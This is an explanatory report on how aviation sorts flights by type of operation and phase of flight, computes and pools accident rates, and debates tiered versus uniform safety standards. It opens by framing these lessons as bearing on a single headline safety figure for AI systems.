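# Aviation accident rates by type of operation and phase of flight, and what they imply for a single AI safety figure

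## How aviation counts accidents and sorts flights

Aviation authorities measure safety by accident rate, the number of accidents divided by the amount of flying. The best-known rate is that of the scheduled airlines, which people usually have in mind when they call flying safe. Commuter lines with nine-seat airplanes, charter companies, air ambulances, flying schools and private owners operate under other rules and have higher accident rates. So the claim that flying is safe is incomplete without the type of flying. When a developer quotes one safety figure for an AI system that people use for many unrelated things, the figure is incomplete in the same way. Aviation has spent far longer than AI developers have working out how to sort its activity before calculating rates.

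US statistics put two crashes from early 2025 in different categories, although both airplanes belonged to companies that sell seats to the public. On 6 February a Cessna 208B Caravan, flying as Bering Air flight 445 from Unalakleet, Alaska, to Nome, stalled and fell onto sea ice, killing the pilot and all nine passengers. A week earlier a regional jet and a military helicopter had collided in Washington, killing 67 people. Cooper (2026), in *Flying too slow while overloaded in icy conditions caused last year’s deadly*, also reports that no plane crash in the US had killed ten people since 2022.

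### What counts as an accident

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates US aviation accidents and publishes the statistics, uses the legal definition in *§ 830.2 Definitions* of the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. An accident is an occurrence associated with the operation of an aircraft, from when anyone boards intending to fly until everyone has got off, in which a person dies or is seriously injured or the aircraft is substantially damaged. A fatal accident is one that causes a death within 30 days.

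Whether an event counts as an accident often depends on the details of the definition. Serious injuries include any fracture other than a simple fracture of the fingers, toes or nose, and any injury that leads to a hospital stay of more than 48 hours beginning within a week. Substantial damage is damage that affects the aircraft's strength, performance or handling and would normally require major repair. The regulation excludes the failure of a single engine and damage to landing gear, tires, flaps, brakes or wingtips. An otherwise normal flight therefore counts as an accident if a flight attendant breaks an ankle in turbulence, but if one engine fails on an airliner and it lands with everyone unhurt, the event is only an "incident". Near-collisions are also incidents, so accident rates don't include them.

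Most accidents at large airlines are not crashes in the everyday sense. The NTSB's *Aviation Data & Stats* lists 31 in 2018. In 18, someone was seriously hurt but the airplane had no substantial damage, and in 12, the airplane had substantial damage but no one was seriously hurt. The remaining accident killed one person.

The NTSB includes suicide, sabotage, terrorism and aircraft theft in its accident counts but excludes these intentional acts from its accident rates, according to the glossary of its *Statistical Reviews* (2026). Dividing the published count by the published hours may therefore give a slightly higher figure than the published rate.

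### From counts to rates

In 2018, the NTSB counted 31 airline accidents and 1,275 accidents in general aviation, which is mostly private flying. Comparing these counts means little without knowing how much each group flew, which is called its exposure. The accident rate is the number of accidents divided by exposure.

Accident rates are usually given per 100,000 flight hours or per million departures, and a rate is useful only if its unit is stated. For example, a hypothetical airline with two accidents in 400,000 flight hours has a rate of 0.5 per 100,000 hours. If its flights average two hours, it made 200,000 departures, and its rate is 10 per million departures.

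Exposure is harder to count than accidents. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US flying, supplies the hours and departures of airlines and scheduled commuter carriers. For charter and private flying, the NTSB relies on an FAA activity survey, so the denominator of the accident rate is an estimate. Hours and accidents can also cover slightly different periods. The Department of Transportation's rules for small carriers, in the eCFR's *§ 298.2 Definitions*, count aircraft-hours from takeoff to touchdown, while the accident definition starts at boarding. Where hours are counted this way, a passenger's broken leg during taxi counts as an accident, but the taxi time isn't included in the hours.

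### Four types of operation

US statistics group civil flights by the numbered "Part" of the federal aviation regulations that governs each one. The boundaries between groups come mainly from the eCFR's *§ 110.2 Definitions*.

| Type of operation | What puts a flight there | Source of exposure figures |
|---|---|---|
| Part 121 (airlines) | Scheduled flights by any jet, or by any airplane with more than nine passenger seats; larger charters; cargo airplanes with a payload capacity above 7,500 pounds | FAA data |
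| Part 135 commuter | At least five round trips a week on a published route, in a helicopter or a propeller airplane with nine passenger seats or fewer | FAA data |
| Part 135 on-demand | Time and places agreed with the customer, in a helicopter or an airplane of up to 30 seats; small cargo flights; small scheduled services with fewer than five round trips a week | FAA survey |
| General aviation | US civil flying outside Parts 121 and 135 | FAA survey |

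Some of these categories differ only slightly. A nine-seat propeller airplane flying a published route five times a week counts as a commuter operation, but the same service four times a week counts as on-demand. Regulators have also changed the definitions, most notably that of commuter operations in 1997.

A regional jet on a scheduled route, like the one lost in Washington, flies under Part 121 with two pilots. According to an airline pilot writing in *Tech Talk*, a column of the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), the crew receives a flight release at the airplane, a stack of papers with the route, fuel, weather and alternate airports. A dispatcher, often far away, prepares it. The captain and the dispatcher must both sign it, and under the eCFR's *§ 121.663 Responsibility for dispatch release* they may do so only if both believe that the flight can be made safely. The dispatcher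 then follows the flight and, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 121.533 Responsibility for operational control* (2014), must cancel or replan it if either of them concludes that it cannot continue safely as planned.

Bering Air flight 445 was a Part 135 flight with nine passengers and one pilot. The rules allow a single pilot to carry passengers in cloud if the airplane has an approved autopilot and the operator is authorized to use it in place of a second pilot. The NTSB's investigation report, *In-Flight Loss of Control and Impact with Pack Ice* (2026), records that the pilot had about 2,500 flight hours and had passed his yearly line check, yearly competency check and six-monthly instrument check. There were fewer safeguards on the ground. The dispatcher described his training as "very basic" and learned on the job. The director of operations had the authority to release flights,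 and in practice someone released a trip before its first leg and not again until the airplane was back in Nome. The NTSB has repeatedly asked the FAA to require most Part 135 operators to use certificated dispatchers who share responsibility for each flight with the pilot, as they do at the airlines.

Even the NTSB has described this flight as both charter and commuter, which the regulations treat as different things. Its report calls it a "scheduled charter flight", while its press release, *Bering Air Crash Attributed to Excess Aircraft Weight and Improper Airspeed Management* (2026), calls it a "scheduled commuter flight".

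In April 2018, a Cessna 208B (the same model as flight 445) was on an on-demand flight carrying mail to the Alaskan village of Atqasuk. The pilot was flying by sight. About 15 minutes out, he checked the village's automated weather report and remembered a visibility of seven miles, which did not match what the station had reported. He ended up in cloud or similar conditions. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* records one minor injury and substantial damage, and the event counted as an accident because of the damage.

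In general aviation, the pilot often does every job involved in a flight. A private owner taking two friends to lunch in her four-seat airplane checks the weather and the fuel, decides whether to go, and flies. She needs a pilot certificate, but the rules for commercial operators in the eCFR's *Part 119* do not apply to her, so she has no dispatcher or list of approved airports. Of the 1,292 general aviation aircraft that had accidents in 2018, 852 were on personal flights like hers and 202 were on instructional flights. Most of the rest were doing work such as spraying crops, towing banners or flying executives. Some general aviation flights carry paying customers outside both airline and charter rules. Part 119 exempts nonstop sightseeing flights that return to the same airport and stay within 25 miles of it, provided that the operator holds a letter of authorization.

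Other countries classify flights differently. SKYbrary's *Operation Type Taxonomy* (2022) reproduces the operation types used by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation. The first is commercial air transport, the carriage of passengers, cargo or mail for pay, with scheduled services listed first. European Union law also starts with commercial air transport, then separates specialised work such as crop spraying from non-commercial flying, which it divides by the complexity of the aircraft. Neither scheme exactly matches the American nine-seat line, so a "commercial" rate from Europe and a Part 121 rate from the US may cover different fleets.

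### The operating envelope of an airline

An operating envelope is the set of conditions, kept in place by rules and practice, within which people use a system and within which it built up its safety record. For a scheduled airline much of it is written down in one document, the operations specifications, which the carrier must obtain from the FAA. The eCFR's *§ 119.49 Contents of operations specifications* sets out the contents. They include:

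- every aircraft the airline may use, by type, registration and serial number
- every regular and alternate airport
- the authorized routes and areas, with their limitations
- time limits for overhauling and inspecting airframes, engines, propellers and emergency equipment
- the method for controlling weight and balance

The airline may use only the aircraft and airports on the list. Part 119 can require it to fly proving tests, under the rules that would apply in service, before it starts a new kind of operation. Part 119 also forbids a carrier to advertise a service it has no authority to fly.

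Crew requirements are the other large part of the envelope. Airline captains and first officers need an airline transport pilot certificate, which normally requires at least 1,500 flight hours. Part 117 of the regulations also requires that passenger airline pilots get at least ten hours of rest before a duty period. A dispatcher must sign off too, so several people have a chance to stop an ordinary airline flight before it leaves.

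Commuter carriers must list their aircraft, airports and routes in much the same way. On-demand operators are given only a kind and area of operations, with no list of airports, which is hard to avoid when customers choose the destination. Pilot experience does not neatly separate the types of operation, since the pilot of flight 445 had well over 1,500 hours.

Operators also do not always stay within their approved envelope. Flight 445 took off almost 1,000 pounds above its weight limit for icing conditions. It met freezing droplets of a size for which the airplane was not approved, in icing worse than forecast, and it flew farther from shore than it could have glided after an engine failure. The NTSB named the excess weight as a cause because it raised the airplane's stall speed; the distance from shore did not contribute. Investigators found that the same airplane had flown overweight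 on five other flights in the preceding days, and that the FAA's oversight had missed the pattern. The accident still counts in the Part 135 figures because the NTSB sorts flights by the rules that governed them, whether or not the flights obeyed those rules. The accident rate therefore reflects how operators actually fly, including when they exceed the limits.

### Phases of flight

Accident statistics also divide each flight into stages. The standard list is CICTT's *Phase of Flight* (2013), from a joint team of ICAO and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a body of US government officials and industry leaders. An uneventful flight runs through the phases in this order:

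- **Standing, pushback and taxi:** everything on the ground before takeoff power, and again after leaving the runway.
- **Takeoff:** from takeoff power to 35 feet above the runway.
- **Initial climb:** from there to the first planned power reduction or 1,000 feet, whichever comes first.
- **En route:** the rest of the climb, the cruise, any holding, and the descent as far as the point where the approach begins.
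- **Approach:** from that point to the flare, when the pilot raises the nose just before touchdown.
- **Landing:** from the flare until the aircraft leaves the runway or stops on it.

The list also includes maneuvering (aerobatics and deliberate low flying), emergency descent, uncontrolled descent, a post-impact stage and "unknown". The phases differ greatly in length. An airliner finishes takeoff and initial climb within a couple of minutes, while "en route" covers nearly all the rest of its time in the air.

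An accident can run through several phases, so the NTSB uses the phase of the defining event, the one event in the sequence that it uses to categorize the accident. Choosing that event takes some judgment, as Flight 445 shows. The airplane slowed more than 30 miles from Nome, probably before the start of its approach, which would make the phase "en route", although the passengers would have said they were coming in to land. Seconds later it was in uncontrolled descent, which is another phase.

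### Pooled rates

One rate for several types of operation together is a pooled rate. It equals total accidents divided by total exposure, which works out as an average of the separate rates, each weighted by that type's share of exposure:

R = sum of (share of exposure × rate)

The overall accident rate is the sum of each flight type's exposure times its accident rate, divided by total exposure. This makes it an average of the types' rates, weighted by each type's share of total exposure. Together, these shares are called the mix.

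In an invented example, type A has 1 accident per 100,000 flight hours and makes up 90 percent of the hours, while type B has 10 per 100,000 and makes up 10 percent. The pooled rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 per 100,000 hours. Passengers on A face about half that rate, and passengers on B face about five times that rate. Type B accounts for a tenth of the flying but more than half of the accidents.

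If B grows to 20 percent of the hours and both rates stay the same, the pooled rate rises to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8. If both rates also fall by a tenth, to 0.9 and 9, the pooled rate is 2.52, which is still a third higher than at the start even though both types of flying have become safer.

The shares used to pool accident rates have to be in the same unit as the rates. If A's flights last three hours and B's last one, and B flies a tenth of the total hours, then B makes a quarter of the departures. A pooled rate per departure should therefore use a quarter as B's share.

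## The case for one headline accident rate

Airlines, manufacturers and regulators publish pooled accident rates every year, although pooling hides the differences between kinds of flying. One good reason to publish them is that anyone can understand how they change over time without knowing how the industry sorts its flights. For example, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents more than 370 airlines, reports that airlines worldwide had one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

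### What one figure makes possible

When traffic grows, raw accident counts understate progress. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports about 20 percent fewer accidents in 2016–2025 than in the previous decade. Departures rose by 22 percent, so the accident rate fell by 35 percent. The fatal accident rate fell by 60 percent. Boeing and IATA count different fleets and use different definitions, but both find a large improvement, so it is unlikely to result from how one organization counts.

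A single rate also lets people compare years, with some care. IATA's rate fell from 1.42 accidents per million flights in 2024 (54 accidents) to 1.32 in 2025 (51 accidents). If accidents happen independently, a year with an expected count of 51 will often have about seven more or fewer by chance (the square root of 51 is about 7), so a fall of three is weak evidence that flying became safer.

For this reason IATA tracks a five-year average. According to its *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026), that average fell from 1.97 in 2016 to 1.26 in 2021 and has since stayed between 1.25 and 1.31. Airlines have made little measurable progress on the all-accident rate since 2021. IATA argues that inflation hides some improvement. Damage counts as an accident if the repair costs more than $1 million or 10 percent of the aircraft's reserve value, whichever is lower. IATA has not raised the dollar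 limit since 2005, so milder damage now qualifies.

Outsiders can use the figure to hold the industry to account. The 55 states in ICAO's European region aim to keep their accident rate on a downward trend. According to ICAO's *EUR 2025 Annual Safety Report* (2025), the rate rose from 2.46 per million departures in 2024 to 2.70 in 2025. That is two or three extra accidents, which is weak evidence that flying there became more dangerous. But the target and the rise are public, and the states have to explain them. If each state could choose which part of the data to report, most could find one that had improved.

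Accident rates for small categories of flights are also hard to interpret. IATA publishes a separate rate for turboprops (propeller airplanes with turbine engines) operated by airlines from the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. That rate was zero in 2024 and 64.86 per million flights in 2025, when there were four accidents in roughly 62,000 flights. Those two rates are not enough to tell whether the airlines had become more dangerous.

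### Four counts of the same year

The worldwide figures for 2025 differ by more than a factor of two. ICAO published its latest Safety Report in July 2026. The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent organization, counted accidents in its *2025 Safety Report* (2026) but did not calculate a rate.

| Publisher | 2025 figure | Aircraft and operators | Events | Deaths, including people outside the aircraft |
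|---|---|---|---|---|
| IATA | 1.32 per million flights (51 accidents, 38.7 million flights) | Jets and turboprops of at least 5,700 kg on commercial passenger or cargo flights, including charters; no business jets | Any death; major damage above the cost limit; total loss of the aircraft. Injuries alone do not count | 429 |
| ICAO | 2.2 per million departures (85 accidents, about 38 million flights) | Airplanes over 5,700 kg on scheduled commercial flights | Death, serious injury or damage that would normally need major repair | 387 |
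| Boeing | About 1.09 per million departures (36 accidents, 33.1 million departures; arithmetic) | Jets over 60,000 pounds (27,216 kg), passenger and cargo, including charters; none built in the former Soviet Union or China | Similar to ICAO's, but without nonfatal injuries from turbulence, boarding or evacuation, and without events of undetermined cause | 83 |
| Flight Safety Foundation | 101 accidents, no rate | Any aircraft model certified for more than 14 passengers, including old piston airplanes; scheduled, nonscheduled and cargo flights | ICAO's definition | 453 |

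All of the rates use the same unit, since a flight and a departure are the same thing here. IATA and ICAO also divide by almost the same number of flights, so most of the gap between their rates must come from which events they count.

ICAO's European list has 25 accidents on scheduled flights in 2025. Six were encounters with turbulence, six happened during ground handling and two during evacuations. None of those 14 is in IATA's list of 51 accidents, and only six of the other 11 are. IATA classes a broken bone in turbulence as an injury, not an accident. ICAO therefore reports 2.70 accidents per million departures for Europe, while IATA reports 1.30. ICAO also assigns accidents to Europe by where they happened, while IATA does so by where the airline is registered.

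Turbulence has a similar effect on the Flight Safety Foundation's count, accounting for 26 of the 101 accidents. Boeing excludes nonfatal turbulence injuries. It also counts only jets, not turboprops, and its weight limit excludes the smallest regional jets.

Despite these differences, the three organizations that give figures for both years all report fewer accidents in 2025 than in 2024: IATA's count fell from 54 to 51, ICAO's from 95 to 85 and the Flight Safety Foundation's from 140 to 101. But ICAO's count of fatal accidents fell from ten to four, while IATA's rose from seven to eight. With so few fatal accidents, one or two decisions about what to include can reverse the trend. This is a good reason to use all accidents as the headline measure, even though most of them kill nobody.

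The comparison works only if the definition stays the same. IATA gave the 2023 rate as 0.80 in an older fact sheet but now gives it as 1.16, after revising its criteria and data. Comparing the old figure with the new 2024 rate of 1.42 would give a rise of 78 percent instead of the 22 percent in the revised series. ICAO's rate also rose sharply, from 1.87 accidents per million departures in 2023 to 2.56 in 2024 (ICAO, 2025), before falling to 2.2.

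### Why Air India Flight 171 is missing from Boeing's count

On 12 June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787-8 crashed soon after takeoff from Ahmedabad, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. The crash accounted for 67 percent of the deaths in ICAO's total for the year, according to Flight Safety Foundation figures, but Boeing's total includes none of the deaths from this crash.

A study group at ICAO assigns each accident to a category, such as runway excursion or loss of control in flight. When Boeing published its summary in April 2026, the group had the Air India crash under "unknown or undetermined", so Boeing left it out. Boeing excludes every event in that category until the official investigation determines the cause. It says this rule fits the industry's efforts to identify and reduce the most dangerous kinds of accident.

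Adding Air India 171 back raises Boeing's count only from 36 accidents to 37, and the rate from 1.09 to 1.12 per million departures, but it raises deaths about fourfold, from 83 (67 on board and 16 outside the aircraft) to 343. Because Boeing excludes the crash, its table of airplane types also lists no hull losses (airplanes destroyed, or damaged and never repaired) for the 787.

Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, follows the same rule, which weakens any suspicion that Boeing, which built the airplane, is protecting its own record. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* describes the Air India crash but leaves it out of the statistics because investigators have not yet classified it. Airbus counts three fatal accidents in 2025, down from four in 2024. Including Air India would make it four in both years.

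The rule makes sense for a company sorting accidents by cause to prevent them. It works badly for anyone who wants to know how many people died in a given year, and that total can change years later. Boeing's 2026 edition restored EgyptAir Flight 804, which crashed in 2016, because the ICAO group had recently moved it from "unknown" to a category for fires.

ICAO's figure of 387 deaths equals the combined deaths in four crashes: an Air India jet (260), the midair collision in Washington (67), a Russian turboprop (48) and a Honduran turboprop (12). It therefore appears to leave out the UPS cargo jet crash in Louisville in November, which killed at least 14 people. Boeing classes that flight as a charter, and ICAO's figures cover only scheduled flights.

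### The spread inside one rate

IATA's 1.32 combines two groups with very different accident rates. Its member airlines had 0.72 accidents per million flights in 2025, and all other airlines had 3.09. Members had 21 of the 51 accidents, and the published rates imply that they flew about three quarters of the flights. The weighted average is 0.75 × 0.72 + 0.25 × 3.09 = 1.31, which matches the headline rate apart from rounding. The headline rate is nearly twice the members' rate and less than half the rate of the other airlines.

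IATA membership may not be the cause of the difference. IATA requires eligible members to pass a safety audit, and airlines outside the audit program mostly fly turboprops, which had 4.08 accidents per million flights worldwide, compared with 1.03 for jets. Aircraft type explains only part of the gap, because subtracting the members' jet flights and accidents from the world total gives a rate above 2 per million for jets at other airlines, about three times the members' 0.70.

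The gap also varies by region. In Africa, members had 1.60 accidents per million flights and other airlines had 22.62. In Asia-Pacific, members had the higher rate, 1.08 against 0.50, but the region had only six accidents, so one more or fewer would change the comparison.

Boeing's regional figures cover ten years, which makes them steadier. They group jet accidents by the operator's home country.

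| Home region of operator, 2016–2025 | Accidents | Accidents per million departures | Fatal accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia and Pacific | 61 | 0.65 | 8 |
| North and Central America and Caribbean | 98 | 1.11 | 8 |
| Middle East | 16 | 1.21 | 3 |
| Europe and North Atlantic | 88 | 1.22 | 8 |
| South America | 21 | 1.46 | 3 |
| Eastern and Southern Africa | 10 | 3.70 | 1 |
| Western and Central Africa | 12 | 23.26 | 0 |

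The highest rate is about 36 times the lowest. Western and Central Africa had 12 accidents in ten years, from only about half a million departures, or 0.2 percent of the world total. Because its share of departures is so small, even a large change in the safety of jet travel there would barely move the worldwide rate. Without that region, the worldwide rate would be about 1.03 instead of 1.07.

The same region also shows the danger of dividing the data too finely. Its jets had no fatal accidents in the decade, but that is little evidence that they were safer than the others in the table. At the worldwide fatal accident rate, an operation of this size would have one roughly every 180 years, and even at ten times that rate, a decade without one would be more likely than not. The all-accident rate is much better evidence, and it suggests the region's jets were less safe.

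Regions also improve at different speeds. The accident rate Boeing reports for Asia and Pacific operators fell from 1.53 in 2006–2015 to 0.65 in 2016–2025. For operators in North and Central America and the Caribbean, it went from 1.10 to 1.11, although their fatal accident rate fell. The 35 percent drop in the worldwide accident rate therefore doesn't mean that the rate dropped in every region.

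### Which questions the rate can answer

A headline rate is good evidence about the whole activity it covers over long periods, if its definition stays the same. It can show whether airline flying has become safer since the 2000s and whether safety has kept pace with traffic. A rate for one year can reveal a sudden large deterioration, but a difference of a few accidents from the year before is mostly noise.

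The accident rate does not give a passenger's chance of dying. IATA counted 51 accidents in 2025, of which 43 killed nobody, and the most common type was a tail strike, in which the airplane's tail hits the runway. IATA publishes a separate measure, fatality risk, which adds up the share of people on board who died in each accident and divides the sum by the number of flights. In 2025 it was 0.17 per million flights, or about one in six million, and 0.07 per million for IATA members.

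The worldwide rates above also exclude business jets and private flying in small airplanes, which has a much higher accident rate in the US. The Flight Safety Foundation counts corporate jets separately, and they had 13 fatal accidents in 2025, one more than all airliners combined. A traveler deciding whether to board a chartered business jet or a turboprop in Western Africa needs a rate for that kind of flight, even though it is less certain because it is based on few accidents and a small number of flights.

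## Should the standard vary with the type of flying, or be the same for every paying passenger?

The FAA holds different kinds of flying to different safety standards, an approach it calls the safety continuum. It demands far more of an airliner than of a four-seat private airplane. Pilots' unions, and on many points the NTSB, defend "one level of safety", the principle that people who buy a seat should get the same protection however small the airplane. Under the FAA's approach, a pooled accident rate has no single target to meet because each type of operation has its own, whereas the unions' principle would set a common target for at least the flights that sell seats to the public.

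### The safety continuum in numbers

In *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016), which rewrote the Part 23 design rules for small airplanes, the FAA said that one level of safety may not suit all aviation. It accepts more risk and requires less proof when people use an aircraft for personal transportation. The crash of a full airliner can kill hundreds of people who had no say in how the airline trained its crew or maintained the airplane, whereas the owner of a four-seater chose it, looks after it and decides whether to take off.

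The FAA's *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (2011), an advisory circular that describes one acceptable way to meet a rule, puts numbers on the continuum for equipment failures. The FAA calls a failure condition catastrophic if engineers expect it to kill several people on board, or to kill or incapacitate a pilot, normally with the loss of the airplane. A display that shows a false horizon to a pilot flying in cloud could do this. The average probability of each such condition per flight hour must stay below a limit that depends on the airplane's class.

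| Class | Typical airplanes | Limit for each catastrophic failure condition, per flight hour | Assurance level for the main system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One piston engine, up to 6,000 pounds | 1 in 1 million | C |
| II | Several piston engines, or any turbine engines, up to 6,000 pounds | 1 in 10 million | C |
| III | Any of these engines, above 6,000 pounds | 1 in 100 million | B |
| IV | Commuter category, with up to 19 passenger seats | 1 in 1 billion | A |

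The assurance level sets how much checking the makers of software and complex electronics must do, with A the most demanding. Airliners have their own design rules but face the same limit as Class IV, one in a billion, which is a thousand times stricter than the Class I limit. A new airplane like the Cessna Caravan of Bering Air flight 445, with one turbine engine and a weight above 6,000 pounds, would typically be in Class III. In every class, no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

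The FAA allows for judgment in borderline cases. It may treat a pressurized single-engine airplane that flies high and far as Class II, and it gives small airplanes some credit for gentle handling and low stall speeds, which make a failure easier to survive.

The Class I limit comes from arithmetic on the accident record. Single-engine airplanes under 6,000 pounds had about one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours in restricted visibility. Failures of the airplane's systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 100,000 hours, and the FAA decided that a new design should do no worse. It assumed that an airplane has about ten possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

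1 in 10,000 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1 in 1 million

Engineers derived the airliner limit by the same steps, starting from a better safety record. They took a rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours, attributed a tenth of those accidents to system failures, and divided the result among about a hundred possible failure conditions. The thousandfold gap between the two limits overstates the difference in what the FAA tolerates. Summed over all conditions, the limits allow system failures to destroy a Class I airplane once per 100,000 hours and an airliner once per 10 million, a ratio of 100. The remaining factor of ten comes from the larger number of systems that can fail on an airliner.

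The FAA started from how often private pilots were already crashing, not from how much risk they knowingly accept, so a type of flying with a poor record gets a looser limit. Someone who thinks that record is unacceptable has no reason to accept a limit based on it.

The FAA defends the looser limits mainly on grounds of cost. Pilots' decisions cause most general aviation accidents, often because the pilot has lost track of terrain or weather. Displays that show both could prevent some of these accidents if owners can afford them. The FAA introduced the four classes in 1999 to make such equipment easier to approve. It argues that under one strict class the displays would have cost too much for most Class I and II airplanes, so a looser limit on a component can make the whole flight safer. It cites a study of Capstone, a program that put new avionics into small airplanes in Alaska, which found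 lower accident rates. The study is decent evidence that the equipment helps. Crediting the four classes also depends on the FAA's judgment that owners would otherwise have gone without it, because nobody could observe the same fleet under a single strict class.

### What replaced the four classes

New small airplanes must now meet the performance-based requirements of the 2016 rewrite, which the FAA says keep the old level of safety and raise it for icing and loss of control. The rewrite classifies airplanes by how many passengers they carry instead of by engines and weight: up to one in Level 1, two to six in Level 2, seven to nine in Level 3 and ten to nineteen in Level 4. The usual reason for stricter limits on larger aircraft, given by the aircraft wiring company Lectromec, is that one failure can kill more people.

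Industry standards supply much of the detail. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Safety Assessment of Systems and Equipment in Small Aircraft* defines the failure categories and the methods of analysis, and a simpler ASTM method covers Levels 1 and 2. The FAA still lists the 2011 circular as active. The circular interprets the pre-rewrite rules, which still matter to anyone modifying an older design.

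In July 2025 the FAA extended the same thinking to recreational flying with its Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC) rule. The rule covers light-sport aircraft, whose manufacturers declare that the aircraft meet industry standards instead of getting full FAA design approval. The old definition limited most of these airplanes to 1,320 pounds and two seats. MOSAIC allows four seats and replaces the weight limit with a stall speed limit, so heavier airplanes qualify if they can land slowly. A pilot with only a sport certificate may still carry just one passenger. The FAA places the category between amateur-built airplanes, which get less scrutiny, and Part 23 airplanes, which get more.

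### Targets by type

Accident targets also vary by type of flying. The FAA and the general aviation industry aimed to cut that sector's fatal accident rate by 10 percent between 2009 and 2018 and succeeded, according to the FAA's *General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025). They now aim to cut it by a further one percent a year. The rate was 0.89 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours in fiscal year 2018 and an estimated 0.68 in 2024. A fall of one percent a year would have brought it to about 0.84, so the sector was well ahead of its goal in 2024, though 337 people still died that year. The rate also fluctuates, reaching 0.95 in 2019 and 0.90 in 2022, so one good year is weak evidence of lasting improvement.

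The United States Helicopter Safety Team, a partnership between the FAA and industry, has set goals for 2029 of 50 percent fewer fatal accidents in commuter and on-demand flying and 10 percent fewer in general aviation, agricultural work and external-load work (carrying cargo outside the cabin). The larger cut applies to the operations that carry paying passengers, which is consistent with the continuum. The FAA words these as goals for the number of accidents, so they would be easier to meet if helicopters flew less.

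### How commuter airlines came under the airline rules

Supporters of one level of safety argue that someone who buys a ticket can't inspect the airplane, test the pilot or compare maintenance programs, and often doesn't know which rules apply. They conclude that the FAA has to judge safety for passengers, and that it shouldn't demand less just because an airplane has fewer seats.

The accident record of US commuter airlines strengthened the case for a single standard. Until 1997, scheduled flights on airplanes with 30 or fewer seats came under Part 135. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, found that in 1980–82 air taxis had about 18 times as many accidents per 100,000 hours as larger carriers, and small aircraft in commuter service had about 7 times as many. But by 1993, commuter airlines' accident rate per 100,000 departures had fallen to a quarter of the 1980 rate, as the NTSB acknowledged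 in its letter of recommendations to the FAA.

But passengers were finding it harder to tell the two kinds of airline apart. Commuter lines took over routes from the major airlines and sold seats under the majors' two-letter flight codes. They also typically painted their airplanes in the majors' colors, so the visible differences began to disappear, according to the NTSB. A traveler could buy a ticket from a major airline and end up on a 19-seat propeller airplane whose pilots worked under weaker training rules.

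Five fatal commuter or regional accidents then happened within a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commuter and Large Air Carriers* (1995). The three that AVweb's *NTSB Accident Statistics for 1994* lists under Part 135 killed 25 people, 15 of them on an American Eagle Jetstream at Raleigh, North Carolina. Even so, commuter airlines had 10 accidents in 1994, down from 16 the year before. The deadliest regional crash of 1994, which killed 68 people on an American Eagle ATR 72 at Roselawn, Indiana, does not support the case for changing the commuter rules, because that airplane had too many seats for Part 135 and was already flying under Part 121.

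The NTSB's 1994 study of commuter airlines focused on the differences between Part 135 and Part 121. According to the NTSB's *Commuter Category Airline Safety*, the agency did the study because of commuter airline accidents and because commuter airlines had twice the accident rate of domestic Part 121 airlines. Its recommendations covered crew training, how to calculate pilots' flight time, and the differences in standards generally.

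Almost everyone welcomed the study. FAA Administrator David Hinson called one level of safety "a top priority", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Same Standards Urged for Small, Large Airlines*. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest pilots' union, had campaigned under that slogan for months. Even the Regional Airline Association, whose members would have to pay, called it a "quality study".

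Regional airlines expected to have to hire licensed dispatchers, train pilots more and accept tighter limits on flying hours, but FlightGlobal reported that neither the FAA nor the association had worked out the cost. The Congressional Research Service warned that the expense could push some commuter airlines to cut service or close, leaving small towns with fewer flights or none. It advised Congress to keep the new rules in proportion to the risk, which is an argument for varying the standard with the type of flying.

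The FAA issued the new rules in December 1995. From 20 March 1997, they required scheduled airplanes with 10 to 30 passenger seats to fly under Part 121. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics warns that this change makes earlier commuter figures hard to compare with later ones. The rules moved the dividing line for scheduled propeller airplanes from 30 seats to nine but left charter flights in Part 135, so paying passengers still did not all get the same level of safety. Flight 445 carried nine passengers, the most a scheduled Part 135 flight can carry.

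### Paying passengers under private-flying rules

Some paying passengers get less protection than Part 135 offers. Balloon rides, parachute jumps, glider sightseeing and trips in old military airplanes can take place under Part 91, the general operating rules that cover private flying. Their operators don't need an operating certificate, operations specifications or an FAA-approved training or maintenance program. The NTSB investigated eight fatal accidents between 2010 and 2019 and found poorly trained pilots, bad decisions and inadequate maintenance (*Enhance Safety of Revenue Passenger-Carrying Operations*, 2021).

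Some operators had picked the category with the lightest rules. One sold an aerobatic "air combat" flight and another a sightseeing tour, both as flight instruction, which needs no commercial certificate. A third flew a sightseeing tour as an aerial photography flight. In the first two cases the FAA knew about the practice, but its local inspectors lacked the means to oversee the operators. Glider sightseeing had almost no oversight because the commercial rules omitted it. The FAA had a database of Part 91 air tour operators but not of the others.

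The NTSB considered it likely that customers did not know these flights followed weaker rules. If so, they have not knowingly accepted the risk, and such acceptance is one of the main reasons for a lower standard under the continuum. A skydiver, for example, accepts the danger of the jump but has probably never thought about who maintains the airplane.

The NTSB did not ask for identical rules, though. In 2020 it recommended moving all air tours in powered airplanes and helicopters to Part 135. In 2021 it accepted that Part 135 might be impractical for the other activities and asked the FAA to write national standards that include, for each type, requirements for pilot training, maintenance and management. This would set a minimum standard for anyone who sells rides and let the requirements above it differ. The eight accidents are good evidence of how such flights go wrong, but they can't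 show how the risk compares with other flying, because the board selected only flights that had accidents.

### Scheduled flights sold as charters

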